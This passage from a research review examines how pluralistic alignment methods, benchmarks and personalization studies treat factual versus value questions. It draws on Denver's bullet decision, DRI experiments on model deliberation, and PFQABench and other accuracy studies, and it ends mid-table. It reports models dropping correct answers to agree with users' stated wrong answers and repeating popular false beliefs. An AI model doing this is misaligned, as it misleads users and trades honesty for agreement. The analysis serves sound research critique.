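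Denver's procedure also needs experts whose estimates do not depend on the policy they favour. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, by the American research organization RAND, suggests that such experts may be hard to find. RAND examined experts' views on 15 gun policies and found two distinct groups, one favouring more permissive laws and the other more restrictive ones. The groups appeared to agree on what gun policies should achieve, so RAND's researchers think greater consensus requires stronger evidence about the policies' effects.

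Two experts may both want fewer deaths and fewer restrictions on gun owners but weight these objectives differently. Still, a city that took all its factual estimates from one of these groups would risk letting that group's politics into the supposedly factual half of the procedure. It would do better to show officials both groups' estimates and the evidence behind each. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, 1992) likewise argues that science often fails to influence policy because people overlook available methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgments.

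### What one success can show

The Denver case shows that officials and experts can divide the work in this way, and that a police department and an elected council can both accept the result. Their acceptance does not show that the experts' ratings were correct. Checking the ratings would require records of what happened when officers fired the new bullets.

We also can't tell from one success how often the procedure works. Hammond's followers applied related methods to community planning, water resources and air pollution. Dhami and Mumpower call Denver probably the best known and most influential of these applications, but a failure would have been less likely to become famous. Their article is also a tribute to Hammond, whom Mumpower had worked with, so it is not an independent evaluation.

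The Denver case does not show whether the procedure could work in open conversation. The city had a single decision to make, a limited set of bullets, and identifiable officials who could say what mattered to them. Someone who asks a chatbot about gun control provides none of these, so the chatbot has to choose the options, the dimensions and the sources of the estimates within seconds.

### From separation to deliberation

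US regulators faced the same problem with much less certain evidence. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to distinguish clearly between risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a hazard causes, and risk management, which weighs that estimate against costs and other concerns to decide what to do. This is close to Denver's division of labour. However, the Council recommended a conceptual distinction, with written assessments that the public could read, rather than moving risk assessment to a separate organization.

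The Council also recognized that assessors must make choices that science cannot settle, such as whether to assume that a chemical has a safe dose. It called these choices risk assessment policy and recommended common guidelines for them, so that an agency would not make different assumptions for each chemical. This prevents an official from choosing the assumption that gives the answer she wants. Somebody still has to decide how cautious the guidelines should be, and that decision involves inductive risk.

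By 1996 this had proved insufficient. In *Understanding Risk*, the Council observed that a technically sound assessment could be useless for a decision if it addressed the wrong questions, and that people affected by a hazard might not trust an analysis they had no part in planning. Agencies had often treated the description of a risk as a summary for officials to write after the scientists had finished, when it was too late to measure an effect that nobody had thought to include.

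The 1996 report recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. Affected people would help define the problem and decide what to measure, scientists would analyse it, and their findings might raise new questions for everyone to discuss. The report distinguished getting the science right from getting the right science, meaning research relevant to people's concerns. If residents had helped plan a study of the speed limit, for instance, they could have asked the engineers to measure noise.

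Residents can influence which questions the engineers investigate without influencing the answers, so they don't need to vote on how many injuries the limit would prevent. Similarly, a user can tell a language model that its first answer left out noise. But the conversation includes only that user's questions, not those her neighbours would have asked.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

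Deliberation can be useful even if it doesn't end in agreement. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek proposed in 2007 that it should aim for meta-consensus, in which people agree on which considerations are relevant and how they bear on the options, but may still choose differently. Groups A and B would have a meta-consensus about the speed limit if they accepted the same estimates of its effects and understood that they disagree only because A would give up more travel time than B to prevent an injury.

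Niemeyer and his colleagues developed a measure of this, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants in a citizens' assembly rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a smaller number of policies, both before and after they deliberate. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate c, the correlation between their ratings of the statements, and p, the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is

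DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |c − p| over all pairs).

A score of 1 means that any two people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. Suppose two people mostly disagree about the considerations (c = −0.4) but rank the policies similarly (p = 0.5). The gap is 0.9, so their score is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. If discussion reveals what divides them and p falls to −0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and their score rises to 0.8, although they now agree less about what to do. What Mongin called spurious unanimity therefore lowers the score.

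However, the index does not measure whether people's beliefs are true. The statements mix values, arguments and opinions, and people who share a false belief can still get a perfect score. Its measure of meta-consensus is therefore a weaker standard than the proposal for language models, which also requires the shared facts to be correct.

### Testing language models on meta-consensus

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used the index to study groups of language models. In 1,320 of the study's 1,980 runs, five models answered the survey from a real citizens' assembly, discussed the assembly's topic for two rounds, and then answered the survey again. Some runs used a short instruction to deliberate, and others used a longer one that asked for reasons, respect and attention to other perspectives. In the 660 baseline runs, the models took the survey twice without discussion. The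 experiment covered 12 topics and 11 configurations, including versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and two groups that mixed models from different companies.

The models scored almost as high as people on an automated measure of qualities such as justification, respect and engagement, averaging 2.94 out of 4 compared with 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll. But with the longer instruction, the models' DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the models' gain over the baseline ran from −0.004 to 0.076, so the true effect could be close to zero. Flechtner found no reliable gain with the shorter instruction.

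The largest improvement, about 0.24, came on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative on healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that the models do better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 topics and no topic-level result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

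The models also disagreed much less to begin with. The average distance between participants' survey answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for models. During deliberation, that distance fell by 1.2 for people and rose by 0.3 to 0.4 for models. Part of the initial similarity comes from the design. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner set the randomness of their output to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Even the mixed groups reached only about 9.5, so using copies of one model doesn't fully explain the similarity.

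Flechtner then tried to create more varied groups. For three topics, he sorted the human participants into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations, had a language model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each of the five model participants one description. In 60 such deliberations, the initial distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the DRI did not improve. The models came to agree more about the considerations (+0.066) but not about the policies (−0.008). In the human assemblies, agreement rose more about policies (+0.104) than about considerations (+0.077).

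Flechtner infers that the models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their policy preferences, whereas people do the reverse. The results do not really establish this. If the models had been fitting one to the other, their consistency should have increased, and it did not. The instructions also told each model to adopt its assigned outlook "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, which may have made it less likely to change its answers. Some outlooks drawn from a single person had the same one-fifth share of the discussion as outlooks drawn from clusters of ten or twenty people.

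Flechtner accepts that the pilot was small and that the results apply to off-the-shelf models with ordinary prompts. Newer models have since replaced those he tested. He also cites Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who compared the survey answers of 54 models with those of 526 people after deliberation. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34, although more than half of the models performed about as well as people.

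On this evidence, developers should not treat deliberation among models as a substitute for deliberation among citizens. Flechtner still sees a role for models in summarizing information, translating, or pointing out considerations a participant may have missed, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason. That role is closer to what the proposal to share facts requires, but his experiment does not test it because the simulated discussions included no people. Researchers could test it by surveying people on opposing sides before and after they read a model's answer, adding factual questions to the survey to check whether any new agreement about the facts was correct.

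## How pluralistic methods and datasets treat factual questions

Developers who want a model to present several answers to a question need a rule for which to include. Sorensen and colleagues propose one in their roadmap. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree" with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The Overton window for a question is the set of its reasonable answers, though developers may exclude some for reasons such as safety.

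An answer has to meet only one half of each definition, so wide agreement can make it count as correct even if nobody has checked it. Agreement is a sensible test for value questions. No experiment can verify that cruelty to children is wrong, but near-universal agreement that it is wrong is a good reason for a model to say so plainly. For factual questions, the same test can count false answers as correct. Nearly everyone once believed that the sun goes round the earth. Under these definitions, that belief would have been correct, and so would the opposite answer from an astronomer who had verified it.

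The definition of a reasonable answer has a similar gap. If much of the public believes something that the evidence has refuted, their agreement alone puts it in the window of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they introduce the window for questions with no single established answer, but their formal definition omits that condition. They warn that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. As a remedy, they suggest that the model state how much support each answer has, which they say models struggled to do in 2024.

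A developer could close the gap by letting popularity count only for value questions. An answer to a mixed question would be reasonable if it follows from estimates that the evidence supports and value weights that a substantial group holds. In the speed-limit example, where the limit prevents 2 serious injuries but adds 300,000 hours of travel time, both supporting and opposing it would be reasonable. If the limit prevented 5 injuries, only someone who values preventing an injury at less than 60,000 hours would oppose it, and neither group A nor group B values it that low.

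### A false belief held by 30 percent of people

Suppose that 30 percent of a population believes that antibiotics cure colds. They are wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 1,000 people ask it whether antibiotics cure colds, it answers yes to about 300 of them, because about 30 percent of the population believes this. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that matching a population can reproduce harmful opinions, and suggest restricting the model to a window of reasonable answers. That would help only if the window excluded popular errors, and a belief held by 30 percent of the population is arguably common enough to count as reasonable.

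For steerable pluralism, the result depends on what the user asks the model to reflect. Sorensen and colleagues count a reply as faithful to a perspective if it is consistent with that perspective or follows from it, and they allow single values, political philosophies and whole cultures as perspectives. A model that puts patients' freedom first has no reason to misstate what antibiotics do, because that value implies nothing about bacteria. But a model that answers as one of the 30 percent has to assert the false belief to be faithful. The proposal to share facts therefore needs steering by value weights, because steering by group also brings in the group's beliefs. Developers could refuse to steer towards some perspectives, such as hateful ones, but they could hardly rule out a whole region because many of its people are wrong about antibiotics.

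Whether an Overton-pluralistic answer includes the belief depends on who decides what is reasonable. A poll with a 20 percent threshold would include it even though a panel of doctors would not. Sorensen and colleagues consider using expert annotators but note that this may be hard at scale. They also suggest that developers could list unreasonable answers instead of reasonable ones. That seems practical for old medical errors but much less so for recent rumours.

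A model is sometimes right to repeat a false belief. If a health agency tests a survey on a model before a public campaign, the simulated respondents should be wrong as often as real ones. If they all knew the truth, the agency might conclude that it didn't need a campaign. A novelist may also want a character who demands antibiotics for a cold. In both cases, the user knows that the model is representing someone else's belief. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for similar uses, such as simulating populations and piloting surveys. But matching the public's beliefs is harmful in an assistant that people consult about their own colds.

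### Survey answers as training targets

Researchers often use surveys to measure how well a model reflects a population. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, contains multiple-choice questions and the answers that people in different countries gave. A common score for such data is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers, P, and the population's, Q. If M is the average of the two distributions, the distance is

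d = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Consider three invented survey questions. "Do antibiotics cure colds?" is factual. "Should a doctor put a patient's wishes above the health of the wider public?" is a value question. "Should pharmacies sell antibiotics without a prescription?" is mixed. If 70 percent of people answer no to each question and 30 percent answer yes, a model that always answers no has a distance of about 0.41 from the human answers on all three, and a model that answers no 70 percent of the time has a distance of zero.

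The scores are the same because the formula compares only the model's and the population's answer distributions, whatever the kind of question. Always answering no leaves out a view that many people hold on the value question, but it is the right answer to the factual question. Training the model to match the population more closely on the factual question therefore trains it to be wrong more often.

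The mixed question is the hardest to correct. Suppose 30 percent of people would allow antibiotics to be sold without a prescription, but two thirds of them would do so only because they believe antibiotics cure colds. If everyone knew that antibiotics don't cure colds, support would fall to 10 percent. A model that matches the 30 percent gets a perfect score partly by reproducing the effects of a false belief, although it never states that belief.

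This is a defect when researchers treat a smaller distance as better alignment with human values, but not when they use the dataset to simulate surveys. To measure alignment, they could label the questions by kind and score the factual ones for accuracy instead. For questions that mix facts and values, they would also need to find out how respondents would answer if they accepted the facts, perhaps by stipulating the facts in the question.

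### The same method for opinions and misinformation

In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) applied the same two methods to survey opinions, hate speech and misinformation. They argue that high-stakes work in law, medicine and finance often depends on diverse preferences.

Their first method, pluralistic decoding, changes how a model chooses each word. The model calculates the probability of every possible next word without any comments from annotators (p), and again with each annotator's comment in the prompt (pₐ). Each word then gets the score

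Σ H(pₐ) × [1.2 log pₐ − 0.2 log p],

summed over the annotators, and the scores are the basis for a new set of probabilities. The part in square brackets exaggerates whatever difference a comment made. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, so a comment gets more weight if it leaves several answers plausible. Luo and colleagues wanted the method to give minority preferences more influence.

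The second method, steering, compares the model's internal activations on 50 examples with and without comments from a given perspective. It then adds the average difference to the activations when the model answers new questions.

They tested both methods on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The misinformation task used claims with possible legal consequences and comments from three legal annotators. For hate speech and misinformation, the table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A model scores high only if it finds most of the offending items and wrongly flags few others.

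| Model and method | Distance from survey answers (lower is better) | Hate speech, F1 | Misinformation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no feedback | 0.345 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama, pluralistic decoding | 0.245 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama, steering | 0.291 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemma, no feedback | 0.414 | 36.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemma, pluralistic decoding | 0.239 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemma, steering | 0.289 | 21.4 | 17.8 |

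Pluralistic decoding and steering both brought the models closer to the survey answers. The gains on misinformation were smaller, and no score reached 19. Steering reduced Llama's false alarms, but Luo and colleagues conclude that it did not improve the model's understanding of the task. They think pluralistic decoding helped most on the surveys because they had used a model to generate feedback for every survey question, whereas the other tasks relied on comments written by lawyers.

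Different answers mean different things in the three tasks. In a survey, they are different opinions. In the hate speech task, each prompt states a policy, and a yes under one policy and a no under another can both be right, because a post can violate a platform's rules without violating a criminal law against advocating genocide. Different answers are harder to interpret in the misinformation task, where two lawyers may disagree about whether a claim is false or about whether it is serious enough to matter legally. The lawyers' comments also include sources for checking the claims, so combining the comments could gather evidence as well as represent preferences.

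Pluralistic decoding is a poor way to gather evidence, however. Suppose a model given no comments is undecided about whether a claim is misinformation. One annotator's comment cites a court record and, on its own, raises the probability to 99 percent. Another's vague remark, on its own, lowers it to 30 percent. An ordinary average would be 64.5 percent. Because the decoding formula gives little weight to a confident distribution, it puts the probability at only about 40 percent, and the model would probably answer no.

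This weighting has some appeal for value questions, where one very certain perspective should not override one that leaves several answers open. But for a factual question, it lets a vague remark outweigh a strong source. One could avoid this by having the model first use all the sources to judge whether the claim is false, and then apply each lawyer's standard to decide whether it matters.

### One label for science, law and ethics

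*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion and public safety. Native speakers first labelled each issue as a matter of consensus or pluralism, either worldwide or within a region, and then judged whether the answer was appropriate.

An issue counts as consensus if it has a "broad legal foundation, scientific certainty, or ethical convention". On such an issue, an appropriate answer must firmly take the accepted side, and neutrality can be a fault. On a pluralism issue, an answer must respect local law and culture and must not present one mainstream view as the only truth.

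Chen and colleagues wanted criteria that would allow for cultural differences. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 answers ten times, each time as a native of a different country or region, and found that some pairs of these simulated natives agreed less than 70 percent of the time. This is evidence of how a model imitates national views, and only indirect evidence of what people in those places think.

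Putting science, law and ethical convention under one label hides the different reasons their answers are firm. A parliament can change a law by voting, and an ethical convention can weaken as people change their minds, but neither a vote nor a change of opinion would make antibiotics work against a virus. The guidelines for annotators also list "locally recognized historical conclusions" as an example of regional consensus. If two countries teach incompatible accounts of who started a war, annotators could require different answers to the same factual question in two languages. The guidelines assign an issue to pluralism if different beliefs may lead people to opposite conclusions. Read literally, this includes any scientific question on which enough people hold false beliefs.

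X-Value has a partial safeguard, since annotators also check every answer, sentence by sentence, for invented data, events and laws. The benchmark records the result separately, so other researchers could study factual errors alone. But the overall verdict is a single pass or fail, and one problem of any kind fails an answer. One of the examples given to the models is an answer suggesting that Japan's rapid action in the September 18 Incident of 1931 demonstrated its military superiority. It fails because the case is sensitive, not because the statement is false.

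The ten leading models in the main test matched the human verdicts 69 to 76 percent of the time when they had only a short definition of appropriate values, and 74 to 83 percent when they worked through the annotators' detailed checks. Chen and colleagues then looked at some of the language and topic combinations where models did worst. In Spanish, GPT-5.4 marked answers on reproductive rights as failing for leaving out opposing views, although the annotators thought Spanish law and mainstream debate had settled the matter. In Urdu, Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers that rejected removing women from jobs as failing, because they did not include conservative religious arguments.

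Chen and colleagues regard these as the same mistake of treating consensus as pluralism. Yet agreement about the facts would not settle either question, so neither is purely factual. A developer may have excellent reasons for a model to defend women's right to work without presenting the other side, but they are moral reasons, and the developer should be able to state and defend them as such. A single consensus label makes it easy to present them as if they had the same basis as a scientific finding.

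### Facts that are in dispute

Models can also make the opposite mistake and give one confident answer when good sources conflict. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and tested whether four language models acknowledged the disputes. None did so reliably, and reasoning before answering did more harm than good. Fane and Surdeanu argue that factual questions can have several legitimate answers "depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises". They think a model that confidently gives only one of these fails to represent people, as it would on a subjective question.

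How far expert disagreement supports pluralism about facts depends on the dispute. Historians may disagree about the year a medieval ruler was born because the records conflict, but he was born in only one year, so every user should get the same range of dates. Geographers may give different lengths for a river because they start measuring at different streams. Each figure can be right under its definition, and a model only needs to state which definition it uses.

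Two governments that claim the same territory may agree on whose police patrol it and which country's currency its shops accept, but they disagree about whose claim is legitimate, which depends on law and values as well as history. A model that names one country as the owner endorses that country's claim, but if it replies that ownership is a matter of opinion, it leaves out who controls the territory, which is a fact and probably the one a traveller needs.

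In all these examples, a model can acknowledge the dispute and still give every user the same account of it. It would break the proposal's rule if it told each user only what her own country's authorities say.

The total of 1,139 claims does not show how many of the disputes come from conflicting evidence. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often disagreements with Wikidata are about the meaning of words. Nine language models checked 250 Wikidata statements against matching text from Wikipedia and, on average, rejected 24.6 percent of them. Disagreements about meaning made up 9.7 percent of all checks, or about two in five rejections. The rate ranged from 4 to 26 percent across models. The statements were not selected because people dispute them, so the proportion among Fane and Surdeanu's claims could be quite different.

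Researchers also need a way to find disputes, and the obvious signs can mislead. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched the histories of controversial Wikipedia articles for cases where one edit changed a word and the next changed it back. They removed edits by anonymous users, to filter out vandalism, and changes between near-synonyms. A language model then wrote a question for each remaining pair of words. After annotators checked the results, the researchers had 694 questions with two possible answers each. The annotators' agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

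Marjanović and colleagues set out to study how conflicting information in training data affects a model, not to recommend what models should tell people. But they assume that a controversy has several viewpoints with sufficient evidence for each. A reversed edit shows only that two editors disagreed, and one of them may have been removing an error that the other kept adding. Anyone reusing these questions for pluralistic alignment would first have to examine the evidence for both answers.

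### Designs that separate facts from preferences

A few designs handle correctness and preferences separately. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train one model for several objectives at once. The reward is verifiable for mathematics problems, where a program can check the solution, and non-verifiable for helpfulness, which a person, or a model that imitates one, has to judge.

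Their model has a shared body and a separate output layer, called a head, for each objective. Each head gives every possible next word a score z. The user's chosen weights combine these scores into

w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

and the model converts the totals into probabilities. The weights add up to 1, and users can change them without retraining the model.

Shen and colleagues report that changing the weights shifts the model smoothly towards the chosen objective while other measures stay stable. Of these designs, this one comes closest to providing evidence that facts stay fixed when the weights change, but the evidence is fairly weak because a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems at one setting and 80 at another may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Mathematics problems are also unlikely to lead a model to adapt its answers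 to someone's politics.

The design does not guarantee stable factual answers either, because accuracy can be one of the objectives users weight. Suppose a model with two heads chooses between a correct word and a false but more engaging one. The accuracy head scores the correct word 2 points higher, and the engagement head scores the false one 1 point higher. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on engagement, the correct word leads by 1.4 points and has a probability of about 80 percent. If a user reverses the weights, it trails by 0.4 points and its probability falls to about 40 percent. To keep factual answers stable, a developer would have to exclude false answers before applying the weights, or at least stop users from lowering the weight on accuracy.

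The line between verifiable and non-verifiable rewards also does not match the line between facts and values. The number of injuries that a speed limit will prevent is a factual question, but no program can check the answer when a resident asks. Shen and colleagues count honesty, along with helpfulness and harmlessness, among the human values that depend on subjective judgment. Under that scheme, most facts that matter in politics would be grouped with preferences.

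Sorensen and colleagues propose multi-objective benchmarks, which would make a loss of accuracy easier to see. Such a benchmark reports a model's score on each objective before anyone combines them, making trade-offs explicit. A researcher could include factual accuracy as an objective, vary the weights on the others and check whether accuracy changes. This is a proposed test format, so it does not show that any model would pass.

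Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value profiles separate facts from preferences by selecting the values relevant to each query. For a question about whether antibiotics cure colds, the system should ideally select none, and everyone would get the same answer. For a question about whether to go to work with a cold, it might consider how much the user cares about achievement or other people's welfare. They reported better personalization, but this does not show whether the same factual question gets the same answer under different profiles. The selection step could fail on a question about a vaccine's side effects, because a user's concern for security matters to her decision but does not affect the size of the risk.

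Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model cannot be completely neutral, partly because a moderate view is also a political position and staying silent favours the stronger side. A model can still approximate neutrality by refusing to answer, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, or answering and pointing out its own bias. The paper suggests that developers use a decision tree to choose between these for each type of question. The model would answer questions like "Where can I vote?" directly.

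Fisher and colleagues admit that a fixed tree would struggle with some questions, such as whether human activity causes climate change, because people can interpret the tree's sorting questions differently. It would help to ask first whether evidence could answer the question. The cause of climate change would then go to the branch for direct answers, while how much to spend on preventing it would go to the branch for a range of views.

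They also tested which kinds of reply current models gave. They chose a preferred kind of reply for each set of questions and used GPT-4o to classify the models' replies. A human check of a small sample found 75 percent agreement with GPT-4o's classifications. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, answered 88.6 percent of voting questions directly and presented a range of views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions.

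Fisher and colleagues preferred direct answers to some value questions and several views on some factual ones. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as too cautious partly because it gave several views on 68.8 percent of them. They also counted it in GPT-4o's favour that it presented several views in 82.4 percent of its replies to sincere questions about conspiracy theories. Whether people have a right to something is usually a value question, while whether a conspiracy took place is a factual one. Both choices are defensible, because the Declaration has broad formal support and some of the sincere questions explicitly asked for arguments on both sides. But a model trained on these labels without further guidance might learn to answer value questions directly and give several views on factual ones.

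This experiment compared kinds of reply and did not test whether factual claims stayed the same for different users. Fisher and colleagues describe two other, contrasting forms of neutrality that are more relevant to that question. Under uniform neutrality, a model gives the same answer whatever information it has about the user, which makes answers generic. Under reflective neutrality, it mirrors the user's leaning, which may reinforce the user's biases.

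The proposal to share facts would apply uniform neutrality to the estimates and reflective neutrality to the weights within a single answer. Fisher and colleagues formally define uniform neutrality as giving approximately the same output for any two sets of information about the user. A researcher could apply this definition only to the factual statements and let the recommendations vary.

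## Experiments on how factual answers and value leanings affect each other

Since 2025, several research teams have added chat histories, preferences, personalities or political identities to prompts to test whether information about the user changes a model's factual answers or political stance. Another team tested whether training a model to prefer true statements changes which political statements it favours.

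### Chat histories as a source of error

*When Personalization Misleads* introduced PFQABench, a benchmark with 500 imaginary users, each with a long history of chats with an assistant. For each user, a model answers one question about the user and one about the world. The questions about the world require the model to combine several facts, such as who directed a certain film and where that director was born.

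The researchers chose factual questions on which a user's chat history might mislead the model. For each chat session, they found the ten questions closest to it in meaning. They ranked each user's candidates by how often they appeared and how close their best match was, then drew one from the top 100. The selected question resembles something the user has discussed, but the chats do not contain its answer. The benchmark is therefore a stress test, and its error rates do not measure how often personalization would cause wrong answers to ordinary questions.

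An error is attributed to personalization if the model answers correctly without the history and incorrectly with it. The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5, with four ways of supplying the history, such as retrieving relevant chats or summarizing all the chats in a profile. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8 to 40.4 percent.

The paper attributes the false answers to "representational entanglement". A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the paper claims that a user's history shifts these numbers in a direction that overlaps with the one the model uses for facts. As evidence, it compares Llama's internal representations of its responses with and without the history. They differed more when the personalized answer was false than when it was true. But a false answer uses different words from a true one,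 so we would expect this result whatever caused the mistake.

A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Three of the four methods told the model to answer the question based on the relevant chat history, and the fourth told it to use a summary of that history. A model that follows these instructions and finds nothing relevant may say it does not know or answer with something from the chats, and both count as errors. The main results also omit the same models' accuracy without any history, so readers cannot tell how much the history lowered it. Accuracy did fall as the researchers included more of the history, but either explanation could account for that.

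In a second experiment, small models played students and larger ones played teachers. Students learned less from a teacher that had a user's chat history, and their accuracy was 10.5 percent lower on average. Here too, the prompts differed in more than the history. The ordinary teacher had instructions to explain each answer step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teacher had instructions to answer concisely from the chats.

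### Removing the history's influence

The paper's remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, changes the model's internal activations while it writes. It has three steps.

The first finds the layer of the model where the history has the largest effect. The researchers run each question with and without the history and measure the perplexity of the correct answer at every layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the answer's words, so it is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. If the history raises perplexity from 4 to 10, for example, the relative change is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. They pick the layer with the largest and most consistent changes, both when the history spoiled a factual answer and when the model needed it to answer a personal question.

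In the second step, a simple classifier trained on the same two kinds of case uses the activations at that layer to estimate the probability p that the history is interfering with a factual answer.

The third step adjusts the activations in one of three ways. The history changes the activations by v, and the hard version subtracts v only when p reaches a threshold. The soft version instead adds γ(p − 0.5)s, where γ sets the strength and s is the average activation for correct factual answers minus the average for correct personal ones. The mixed version subtracts v above the threshold and applies the soft rule below it.

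For Llama, the researchers set γ to 3 and the mixed version's threshold to 0.5. If p is 0.9, the soft version adds 1.2s, which pushes the model towards factual answering, while the mixed version removes the history's effect altogether. If p is 0.2, both versions add −0.9s, which makes the model rely on the history more.

The table gives accuracy for Llama when it retrieved relevant chats.

| | Personal questions | Factual questions |
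|---|---|---|
| History without correction | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Hard version | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft version | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Mixed version | 34.8% | 80.4% |

The mixed version kept nearly all the benefit of the history on personal questions and recovered most of the factual ones. But subtracting v returns the activations at that layer to what they would have been without the history, so it should help whether the errors came from entanglement or from the instruction to answer from the chats. The soft version leaves the history in place and pushes along s, a direction associated with factual answers. If the errors came mainly from a shift along such a direction, one might have expected this version to do better, although s is only a crude difference between two averages.

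The classifier may also have learned only to tell general-knowledge questions from questions about the user, its two kinds of training case, rather than to detect interference. That would be useful for a question about a film director, but would help less if a resident asked whether she should support the lower speed limit. The model needs her history to estimate how she weighs injuries against travel time, but must ignore it when estimating how many injuries the limit would prevent, so a single decision to use or drop the history cannot serve both parts of the answer.

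### Accuracy with and without a preference

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions, first without personalization and then with added preferences that a user might state, such as for short answers or practical examples. Its main measure, the breakage rate, is the share of questions a model got right without the preference and wrong with it.

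GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B had the lowest breakage rates, losing about 5 percent of their correct answers. GPT-4o-mini lost 11.5 percent, and the much smaller Mistral 7B lost 26 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step, criticize their own answers or imitate good examples brought no clear overall improvement.

These errors are not sycophancy, because someone who likes short answers has not said which answer they think is true. Okite and colleagues think a request for brevity can cut off reasoning that a hard question needs. On the short questions about misconceptions, requests for brevity did the least harm. Requests for context or examples did more, perhaps because those requests led to more reasoning than the questions needed.

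The breakage rate also counts only losses. A second measure, performance variation, divides the number of questions a model got right both times by the number it got right at least once, and subtracts the result from 1. Even the steadiest models had a variation above 8 percent. For example, a model might get 100 questions right without a preference and keep 95 of them with it. A variation of 8 percent would mean it got 95/0.92, or about 103, right at least once, so it also gained about 3 new correct answers. Its total would then fall only from 100 to 98. Some of this movement could be ordinary inconsistency that would appear if one asked the same question twice, but two users with different tastes would still get different answers to about 8 questions.

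Okite and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no access to a model's internals. One agent answers the question without seeing the user's preference, and a second rewrites the answer to suit it. With this method, the rate at which a model lost a correct answer or failed to follow the preference fell from 20.9 to 18.1 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 26.1 to 18.9 percent for Mixtral 8x7B. The method would also suit the proposal to share facts, since the first agent could estimate injuries and travel time before the second saw the user's priorities. A developer would still have to check that the second agent did not change the estimates.

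Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a framework called PRISK, which compares four conditions: no information about the user, a profile, retrieved conversations, and both. The profile covers ten attributes, such as age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences. This design lets the researchers tell whether a change comes from the profile or the conversations.

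The researchers rewrote questions from three benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge in a conversational style that might lead a model to personalize its answers. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percent, but it often changed the rest of the answer far more. On a separate set of factual questions, an automated judge scored how well each model avoided unnecessary references to the user, out of 100. With a profile, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100 to 12, while GPT-5.4-mini fell only to 97.3. A model can evidently mention a user's job or health where neither matters and still get most facts right. Retrieved conversations alone had little effect on this score, so the profile was mainly responsible.

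### When the user states a wrong answer

The losses are much bigger when a user asserts something false. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models about 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy. Each model answered the questions first alone, then again after the user had written "I strongly believe the answer is" followed by a randomly chosen wrong option. In a third condition, the prompt also contained a short description of the user's age, education, work, income, intelligence and personality.

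The user's opinion lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With the description added, the losses were 15 and 16 points. Losses varied widely between models, from 2 or 3 points to about 30. But for most models, the description made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the user's wrong answer. An exception was Mistral Small 3.2 in law, where adding the description lowered the agreement rate from 67.8 to 57.2 percent.

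| Study | What the prompt added | Compared with | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okite and colleagues | A preference about the answer | The question alone | 5 to 26% of correct answers lost |
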